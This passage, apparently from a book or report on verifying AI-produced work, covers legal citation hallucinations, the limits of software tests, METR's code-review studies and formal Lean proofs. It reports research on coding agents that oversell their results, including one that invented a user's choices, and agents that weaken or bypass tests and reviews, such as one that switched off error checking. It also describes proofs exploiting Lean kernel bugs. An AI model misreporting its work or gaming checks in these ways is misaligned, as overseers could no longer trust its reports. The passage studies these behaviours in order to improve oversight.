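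This rule saves reviewers' time, but it gives up much of what makes AI useful. Applied strictly at IG, where AI cut the average writing time from 87 minutes to 22, it would have stopped the marketing specialists from writing articles nearly as good as the web analysts'. A small business without specialists might have to turn down the work. A looser rule, that people may submit only what they can explain and defend, would let people from nearby fields contribute, but it would still need enforcing under deadlines. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), participants in hackathons (short programming contests) said time pressure made them accept larger pieces of AI output with less scrutiny, even when they normally preferred to review small ones.

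The easiest remedy is to narrow what one person has to vouch for. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes university study materials that AI generates from a course's own documents. A named expert checks that the materials match those documents, which is a much smaller task than checking every claim against everything known about the subject. The materials are labeled for students as AI-generated and expert-checked.

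When a reviewer signs for only part of the work, someone else has to check the rest, or it goes unchecked. An expert who compares study materials with the course documents may not notice an error in those documents. An accountant could honestly sign for the arithmetic in the nurses' spreadsheet, but unless the accountant states that nobody has checked the number of nurses, a minister may take the signature as approval of the whole calculation.

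## Checking facts against sources and code against tests

Reviewers who sign for only part of a piece of work need to know which part they checked. This is easy to get wrong when a fact comes with a source or a program comes with tests, as they often do, because checking against either covers only part of the claim.

### Four steps in checking a fact

Before relying on a paper cited for the Newfoundland staffing plan's claim that retention bonuses save money, a minister would need to check that the paper exists, says what the plan attributes to it and is reliable, and that the plan hasn't left out anything important. The times below are rough guesses for checking one citation.

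| Step | What the checker does | What the checker needs to know | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Looks it up | How to search a catalogue | 2 minutes |
| It says what the report attributes to it | Finds and reads the relevant passage | Enough to follow the paper | 20 minutes |
| It is reliable | Examines the method and looks for later criticism | How studies of this kind go wrong | 2 hours |
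| Nothing important is missing | Searches for other evidence | The field as a whole | Days, with no clear end |

For a report with 60 citations, it would take two hours to look up the sources, 20 hours to read them, and 120 hours (three working weeks) to assess their reliability. An office assistant could look up the sources, but only someone who knows how to evaluate health economics could assess their reliability.

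*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) gives a similar list for legal citations. A free lookup tool catches a case that doesn't exist, and a careful read catches a real case that doesn't support the point. A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a decision, catches a case that another court has overturned. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute can catch an argument that hurts the client. Citators make part of the third step easy, but few other fields keep such a complete record of which sources have stopped being reliable.

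### Sources that don't exist

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, most often fake citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material. The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 on 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

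The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, but some of the decline may disappear as he finds more cases. The database grew by 879 cases between May and November, but only about 700 of the cases in the quarterly figures date from after 17 May, assuming the second quarter's cases were spread evenly. The other 180 or so were probably older decisions that he found late, and he may find more from recent quarters too.

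Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases. The database can't show how common the problem is, because it includes only fabrications that a court noticed and doesn't count the AI-assisted filings that were fine.

A judgment in an English extradition appeal, *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, describes how invented citations got past several professionals. In June 2025, the Crown Prosecution Service, acting for the Romanian authorities, filed a document that cited two cases that do not exist. Nine days later, a junior barrister included the same citations in a second document. Nobody noticed when the court considered whether to let the appeal go ahead. By February 2026, the barristers on the Romanian side had left the two cases out of their main written argument, without telling the court that they were fake. The opposing lawyers then searched the usual databases,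 couldn't find the cases and raised the matter.

The CPS accepted that the citations had probably come from AI, but said the critical failing was that the reviewing lawyer hadn't properly checked the document. Looking up the two case names would have taken a few minutes and hardly any legal knowledge, but the lawyer didn't do it.

Managers reviewed 78 of the same lawyer's other cases, found nothing similar, and concluded that the risk of a repeat was low. But the review covered only one lawyer, so it was poor evidence about everybody else at the CPS. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor had cited another made-up case to the High Court, apparently after an internet search returned an AI answer (quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*). Warnings don't always help. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes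 an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite made-up cases again, then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence".

The judge in the extradition appeal went on to accept the argument that the two fake cases were supposed to support, relying on real cases instead. A false citation doesn't make the sentence it's attached to false, and the same applies to the staffing plan's citation about respiratory therapists.

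Looking up a source also works only if the checker gets it from somewhere other than the producer. In the American case Mata v. Avianca, two lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers submitted copies of the decisions that ChatGPT had also written.

### Real sources that say something else

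In February 2026, a US appeals court observed that AI errors in legal work are now often false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A real case cited for the wrong proposition passes a citator search, and on a quick skim it may even seem to support the proposition because it concerns a related area of law (Advocate Magazine, *How AI introduces errors into your documents*).

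Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer in a Delaware case who used AI to revise a brief. The opposing side told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. This made the errors harder to check, because anyone can search a decision for an exact phrase, but checking a paraphrase requires reading and understanding the decision. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal.

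Even searching for an exact phrase can mislead a checker. The legal news site Above the Law describes a filing that quoted the phrase "make a mockery of the law" as if it came from a particular Supreme Court opinion. The AI system had taken the words from the opinion's list of other cases it cited. Someone searching the opinion for "mockery" would have found the word and might well have approved the quotation.

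Giving an AI system access to real documents doesn't guarantee that it will describe them correctly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better.

If AI systems stop inventing sources but keep misdescribing real ones, a checker who only confirms that sources exist will catch a smaller share of the errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 citations include four to sources that don't exist, eight to sources that don't support the sentence and six to unreliable sources. Confirming that every source exists catches four of the 18 errors, or 22%. If a better system invents only one source but makes the other errors as often as before, the same check catches one of 15, or 7%. The checker finds fewer errors and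 may conclude that the work has few left.

### What the work leaves out

A legal brief can also fail without saying anything false. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey, which found that even the strongest models sometimes concede points the client didn't need to give up, or drop strong arguments from earlier filings. Checking citations doesn't catch these failures, because spotting them requires knowing what a good brief would have contained.

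The staffing plan could have failed in the same way if it had accurately cited one sound study in which bonuses reduced resignations and omitted three equally sound studies in which they made no difference. Every citation would have passed the first three steps, but the minister would still have been misled. A literature search might find the missing studies, but it can't show that there are no others.

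### Asking an AI system to explain

To save time, people can ask an AI system whether a claim is true and read its explanation instead of reading sources. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si et al., 2023) tested this with 80 online workers. People who read a language model's explanation were faster than people who used search results and about as accurate, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. Showing people the model's arguments for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but they did not do significantly better than people with search results. Giving people both search results and an explanation was no better than giving them search results alone.

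Models have improved much since then, so a typical explanation is more likely to be right. But the melanoma study by Xu and colleagues found the same weakness in 2025. These results suggest that checkers should use an explanation mainly to find out where to look. If the explanation names the page of a report that supports a claim, the checker can read that page and ignore the explanation.

### What passing tests establishes

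A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. People usually want more from a program than that it passes its tests:

| Property | What can check it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It compiles | A compiler, in seconds | Almost anything about what the program does |
| It passes its tests | Software, often in minutes | Its behaviour on other inputs |
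| It meets the intent | Someone who knows what the program is for | Situations that person didn't think of |
| It is maintainable | A developer who knows the surrounding code | Problems with changes nobody has planned yet |
| It is secure | A specialist who looks for attacks | Attacks the specialist missed |

(Compiling means translating a program into a form the computer can run. Compilers reject code that breaks the rules of the programming language.)

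For example, suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a program that adds up its retention bonuses. Each nurse who has worked there for at least a year gets $10,000. Some nurses appear in the records twice because they changed wards, and the hospital wants to pay them only once. The system writes this in the language Python:

```python
def total_bonus(records):
    eligible = {r["name"] for r in records if r["years"] >= 1}
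    return 10_000 * len(eligible)
```

The second line collects the names of everyone with at least a year of service. The curly brackets create a set, which keeps only one copy of each name. The last line multiplies the number of names by $10,000. The system also writes three tests:

```python
ana = {"id": 1, "name": "Ana Silva", "years": 3}
ben = {"id": 2, "name": "Ben Okoro", "years": 0.5}

assert total_bonus([]) == 0
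assert total_bonus([ana, ben]) == 10_000
assert total_bonus([ana, ana]) == 10_000
```

The program passes all three tests. It returns zero for an empty list, leaves out Ben, who hasn't worked there long enough, and counts Ana once when she appears twice. But the program identifies nurses by name, so it would count two nurses called Ana Silva as one person and budget $10,000 instead of $20,000. Replacing "name" with "id" in the second line would fix this, but the three tests pass with or without the change.

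The program may have another fault. If "years" means years on the current ward, a nurse who spent seven months on each of two wards has worked at the hospital for 14 months but gets nothing. Whether this is an error depends on what the hospital's records mean, which neither the program nor the tests show.

Let f(x) be the program's result for an input x, and g(x) the result the hospital wants. Passing n tests establishes that

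**f(x₁) = y₁, f(x₂) = y₂, …, f(xₙ) = yₙ**

where y₁ to yₙ are the answers the tests expect. The hospital wants f(x) = g(x) for every set of records it might ever have. The tests say nothing directly about other inputs, and their expected answers may themselves differ from g if whoever wrote them misunderstood the request. That risk is greater when the same AI system writes the program and the tests. A formal proof could cover every possible input, but somebody would still have to specify that two nurses can share a name.

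Security is especially hard to test because ordinary tests cover what ordinary users do. For example, a program might look up nurses by pasting whatever name the user types into a database command. Tests that used only names like Ana Silva and Ben Okoro would pass, but the apostrophe in O'Brien might make the program crash, and an attacker could type a "name" that contains a command to copy or delete the records.

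### Tests compared with human review

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with human judgements of the same work. In its *Research Update* of August 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. Each task had taken people between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the human developers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

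METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand, including four that had passed every test. None was good enough to merge into the project's main code without further work.

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
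| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests helped show whether the core function worked, although one of the four submissions that passed still had a fault there. METR learned little from them about the other problems, which were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed. Because only four submissions passed, these rates are very rough.

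The agent's work was still useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original developers needed for the whole task. These estimates were subjective, and the researchers were not the projects' own developers. Both projects have strict standards, so a company that wanted a quick internal tool might have accepted more of the work.

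The larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), drew on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Its reviewers were four maintainers from three of those projects, the people who decide what goes into the code. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the 296 changes, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

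Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time scored 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests (35 points without the adjustment). Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking other code or not solving the problem. Claude 4 Opus passed many more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its changes, mostly because of poor code quality.

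METR doesn't conclude that AI agents can't write code that maintainers would accept. The agents had one attempt each, whereas people usually revise their code after a review, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The models are also more than a year old, so the gap may have narrowed since the study.

The 68% figure means that maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted, perhaps because standards had changed or because they had missed the original discussion. Maintainability is partly a matter of judgement, so a maintainer's rejection is weaker evidence of a fault than a test that fails for a good reason.

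Tests can themselves be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer and more realistic programming tasks, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the request never mentions, so they reject correct programs. Others check so little that an incomplete solution passes. Human reviewers considered such weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while AI agents doing the same audit put the figure at 4.1%. OpenAI explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and that these tests can be too narrow to judge a different solution.

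The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a tenth of all the tasks are broken ones that these models passed.

### Judgement calls inside crisp tasks

Bowkis and colleagues point out that the tasks AI agents perform can appear crisp and still contain many judgement calls about details. Writing a program to a specification, for example, looks crisp because the tests either pass or fail.

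Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare the accuracy of two AI models on 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and gives 30 answers in a format that the scoring program can't read. Model B gets 70 right and 30 wrong. If the agent counts unreadable answers as wrong, B wins by 70% to 60%. If the agent leaves them out, A scores 60 out of 70, and wins by 86% to 70%. The researcher may have asked only for "accuracy" without thinking about unreadable answers.

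A test might check that the program gives 50% for one right answer and one wrong one, and both versions would pass. To catch the difference, the test would need to include an unreadable answer, and its author would have to decide how to score it. Tests can therefore enforce only the decisions that somebody knew they had to make. An agent that writes its own test for unreadable answers will probably score them the same way it did in the program, so passing that test wouldn't show that the researcher agrees with that choice.

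An accuracy of 86% also looks plausible, and a researcher who developed model A may be too pleased with it to investigate. A score of 8.6% would probably have prompted them to check the code. If the agent's documentation reported "30 unreadable answers excluded", the researcher could decide in seconds whether to exclude them, without reading the program.

### When agents oversell their work

A summary like that is useful only if it is accurate, and coding agents often report more success than they have achieved. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 records of real coding sessions. Some came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers, and the rest from Transluce's own staff. The paper defined overselling as giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the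 session supports. For example, an agent oversells if it says tests pass when it hasn't run them, or leaves an error out of its summary.

| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions assessed for overselling | 4,788 | 3,627 |
| Sessions with overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

In one severe case, a planning tool was supposed to ask the user 16 questions but returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices, recorded them in a file that other agents were meant to follow, and presented a summary of the decisions. In a much milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page. This was a reasonable guess, since the agent had written the link and confirmed that the new version was online.

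The 34.7% covers both kinds of case. It is the share of sessions with at least one misleading claim, so the share of individual claims that misled people could be much smaller. A session counted even if the claim was about something minor or the agent corrected it later. Claude Opus 5, an AI model, made the judgements using written rules that the researchers had refined by spot-checking its decisions. The difference between the two collections is hard to interpret because they involved different users and tasks.

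Overselling may be more common where it is harder to detect. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes often giving agents tasks that are very difficult or whose results are hard to check, and suggests that this probably makes overselling both more frequent and more visible.

Agents sometimes also interfere with the check itself. Transluce found that agents had weakened or bypassed a review or test without permission in 14.7% of SWE-chat sessions and 0.7% of its own sessions. Severe cases occurred in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. One agent switched off error checking in two folders of test files because this was quicker than fixing the errors. A report that all tests pass is therefore good evidence only if the checker knows which tests ran and whether the agent changed them. The simplest precaution is to keep a copy of the tests that the agent can't edit and run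 them again on the finished program.

Omissions are harder to catch. An agent might say that a change is ready to merge without mentioning that it skipped a required review. Transluce found such cases difficult to identify because the judge had to go through the whole session to establish that the review never happened. Transluce decided not to measure laziness for similar reasons.

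## Computer-checked proofs and what people must still check

A coding agent's summary can leave out important details, and its tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. Mathematics offers a stronger check. If an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, software can check every step, so nobody has to rely on the system's account of what it did.

### How a proof assistant works

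A formal proof spells out an argument in so much detail that a computer can compare each step with the basic rules of logic. Several proof assistants do this, and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls Lean the most popular among mathematicians. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem gets_bonus (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (p : P) : Q := h p
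```

The statement comes before `:=`, and the proof comes after it. P and Q can be any two claims. The assumptions are that h is a proof that P implies Q and that p is a proof of P, and the conclusion is Q. The proof, `h p`, applies h to p. Lean confirms that h turns a proof of P into a proof of Q and that p is a proof of P, so the result is a proof of Q. Lean would reject `p` alone as the proof, because p proves P and the conclusion is Q.

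Suppose a hospital gives employees a bonus after they have worked there for a year. Lean can confirm that, under this rule, Ana gets a bonus if she has worked there for a year, but it can't confirm that she has.

A small program inside Lean, the kernel, makes these comparisons. People and AI systems can produce a proof however they like, because the kernel checks the finished proof from scratch. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that the design deliberately doesn't rely on the rest of Lean's software, including the part that translates what an author typed into the form the kernel reads. Someone who trusts the kernel therefore doesn't need to read the proof, however long it is. In Osano's terms, this is a bounded check of an argument that might take a specialist years to follow.

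New proofs can also cite Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that more than 700 people have contributed to.

Until recently, the main obstacle was the labour of writing formal proofs. Formalising Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using more than 13 million lines. Nobody is going to read a proof that long, so it matters what people need to check instead.

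### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

In the Xena Project blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives four questions to ask about an AI-generated Lean proof. The first is whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem people care about.

Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would never accept a proof of it, so anyone who tried to prove it would probably discover the mistake.

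A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone had typed a < 0 instead of a > 0, no natural number would meet the condition. The theorem would then be true because it applied to nothing, and the checker would accept a very short proof.

A successful proof rules out some misformalisations but not others. Buzzard discusses an AI system's recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the AI system managed to prove it. This is good evidence against a definition that accidentally leaves out a group, since the classification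 would then be false, but much weaker evidence against one that is accidentally too broad, since that would make the theorem easier to prove.

Even experts often get formal statements wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing formal statements of the main results of 50 papers from a leading journal. Mathematicians experienced in Lean then reviewed each statement in depth for missing assumptions and wrong edge cases. The team then had AI models audit the statements three times.

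| What the AI audit found | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing of mathematical significance | 32 |
| An assumption missing from the published theorem | 7 |
| A mistake in the formal statement | 11 |

The reviewers had therefore missed mistakes in 22% of the 50 statements. The team had rated 207 papers by how hard their theorems would be to state in Lean. Of the 50 statements, 36 came from the easiest of five categories and none came from the hardest two, which contain 74 papers. The error rate might well be higher for theorems that are harder to state.

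Most of the gaps in the published theorems were trivial. One theorem gave an upper bound that included the logarithm of a quantity, but did not exclude the case where that quantity is 1. In that case the logarithm is zero and the bound fails. A human reader would understand what the author meant, but Lean checks the theorem exactly as written.

The team fixed everything the audit found, and nobody had reported another misformalisation by the time the paper came out. By October 2026, other groups had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements, so those 40 cannot be false. Formal Conjectures, a larger collection of open problems, had 3,604 statements and 511 merged fixes for misformalisations by then. That is about one fix for every seven statements, although some statements may have needed several.

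Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or about one in eight, the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its headline theorem in Lean is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but readers could wrongly assume that the Lean code accompanying a paper proves its main theorem.

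### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

Buzzard's next question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Checking this requires no mathematical expertise, but it may require a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in principle delete a user's files.

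Lean code that compiles may not prove the theorem it appears to prove. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will compile the rest and issue a warning. An author can also add an axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof, or change a definition somewhere in a million lines so that a familiar-looking statement becomes trivial to prove.

People can catch a changed definition by writing a short "challenge" file that contains only the statement and imports only trusted definitions. A tool then compares this statement with the theorem that the long proof establishes. The Lean project launched such a tool, Comparator, in June 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends using it for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

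A bug from September 2026 shows why the list of axioms matters. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company, working with GPT-5.6, found an error in the Lean function that extracts part of a text string. If a program asked for one character at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Combining the two results "proves" that an empty string isn't empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a few lines were enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor put its usual blue tick marks beside them.

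The kernel had worked correctly. The trick relied on an option that lets an author use the result of a compiled program as an extra axiom, beyond the three standard axioms that are enough for most Lean proofs. A checker who looked only at the tick marks would have accepted the proof, but could have caught the trick in a few seconds by using Lean to list the axioms the theorem depended on.

### Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

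Buzzard's last question is about the kernel, which did have a serious bug. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. The disproof had no missing steps, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. The kernel did not check one part of a particular kind of definition, so an author could hide a nonsensical expression there. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

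A second checker that should have caught the false proof also accepted it. Nanoda checks Lean proofs independently and was written by a different person in a different programming language, but the week-old copy used had an unrelated bug that its developers had only just fixed. The invalid part of the proof happened to take a form that got past both programs. De Moura reports that Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

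Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design. As with Goldman's guru and followers, agreement between checkers is weaker evidence if they share a source. But when a researcher at OpenAI used AI to search the kernel for more mistakes, nanoda caught every one the search found. Independent checkers help if people keep them up to date.

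*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a more thorough response. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, began looking for a better safeguard that summer because AI models had become good at finding bugs, and some people worried that an AI system might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner says he has not seen an AI agent try this without being asked to. He then built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. It was ready shortly before its most famous use.

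### What people checked in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. In Mathlib's version, for every complex number s:

**if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor any of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2**

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, consisting of 17,374,215 lines of Lean and a four-page note. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument and thought it would be wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

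A day later, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) answers Buzzard's four questions in turn.

| Question | What people did | What software did |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition | Nothing |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people ran it on their own machines | Compiled it, producing the same exported proof each time |
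| Does it prove that statement? | Wrote a short file containing only the statement | Two independent tools matched it to Alpöge's theorem |
| Does it exploit a bug? | Chose several checkers and ran them | The kernel and the other checkers accepted the proof |

Nobody needed to read any of the 17 million lines. People applied their mathematical judgement to the statement, which is a couple of lines long, and to the library definitions it depends on.

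*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the work of putting the zeta function and the Riemann hypothesis into Mathlib. One difficulty was the point s = 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Lean had assigned one that nobody had deliberately chosen. Fukui recounts that Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed the problem in an early version of the statement. If the value had been zero, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value turned out to be about −0.98, and the statement now excludes s = 1.

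In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, logs the first day's checks. He compiled all 175,187 files without errors and found that the theorem depended only on the three standard axioms. The checker Nanoda verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three minutes, each on a machine running dozens of processes at once. Two older checkers gave no verdict because they didn't support one of the proof's definitions, and Sutherland recorded this separately from a rejection. He ran the checks with Claude Code, so an AI system helped to test a proof that a related system had written. This matters less than it would for a human-style review, since Sutherland published the files and anyone can repeat the checks without Claude.

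Sutherland also found a way to test the statement itself, according to Fukui. Mathematicians have long known that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to certain inequalities about whole numbers, and people had formalised these equivalences separately. One of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, is that for every whole number n ≥ 1,

**σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ)**

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 6, the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 12, and the right-hand side is about 12.8. Anyone with a calculator can test cases like this, whereas few people can judge a formal definition of the zeta function. If that definition had been subtly wrong, it would be surprising for the familiar inequality to follow from it.

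The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case. It is famous, experts had fixed the formal statement before the proof existed, and the person with the proof had no say in the wording. A new theorem often needs new definitions, and the same AI system may write both the definitions and the proof. Browning and colleagues' 22% figure is more relevant to such theorems than the clean result for the Riemann hypothesis.

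### A proved theorem with an unchecked text

People often publish a formal proof alongside an ordinary written one, and it is tempting to assume that checking one checks the other. OpenAI did this in September 2026 for a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The result is that a fluid acted on by an outside force can develop infinite values in a finite time. (The famous million-dollar problem leaves out the force.)

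Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they don't match. They explain the problem with a school-level example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave an AI system a bad proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where the original gives 1. When they asked the system to turn this proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a proof that Lean accepted. The theorem is true and its Lean proof is correct, but the written proof is still wrong.

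In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the size of a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs five, and its proof uses a different calculation. Another estimate differs between the paper and the code in both form and argument.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but argue that it gives no guarantee about OpenAI's written proof. They don't claim that the written proof contains an error. The weaker lemma was evidently enough to prove the theorem, but only the text supports the stronger, four-derivative version. A mathematician who wanted to use that version in other work would need to check it in the ordinary way.

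They also prove that no algorithm can reliably resolve the ambiguities in all mathematical writing, and that this problem is in a precise sense harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Like the results about NP, this applies to mathematical texts in general and doesn't rule out a careful person confirming a particular translation. But someone does have to compare the translation with the original, because, as with spreadsheets, the artefact may not match the claim made about it.

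### Proofs that people have to read

Many AI-written proofs have no formal version, so somebody has to read them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this is harder than checking a formal proof. Prose can be ambiguous, whereas each step in a formal proof has exactly one meaning. A reader of prose may also have to remember an assumption made forty pages earlier, but a formal proof is divided into pieces with explicit assumptions, which a checker can examine one at a time.

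Expert referees find many errors in AI-produced proofs. In February 2026, a project called First Proof released ten lemmas from its organisers' current research to test AI systems. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that experts judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six from a Google DeepMind system. Referees wrote reports on AI systems' attempts at a second batch of problems, and Barkallah and colleagues collected 24 errors in 16 proofs from those reports.

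Referees also make mistakes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, studied 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced in August 2026. No error that the assessments reported in a main result has been confirmed and held up. One reviewer seemed to have found a reversed condition, but the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar over a symbol that marks an event as not happening. The objection was right about the altered formula, which OpenAI had never written, and the project withdrew the objection.

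The finding of "no confirmed error" rests partly on limited checking. Three of the ten results were assessed only once, and a reviewer of another asked for major revisions because several steps were too compressed to check independently. Sienicki and Sienicki classify that result as incompletely verified, which is more informative than calling it right or wrong. All ten results also had formal proofs in Lean, so the doubt is mainly about the written arguments.

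A proof can contain real mistakes even when its conclusion is true. Liu helped develop OSVerify, an AI tool for checking written proofs. One AI agent looks for possible errors, and another decides whether each is real and whether it matters. Liu reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. OpenAI's own review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

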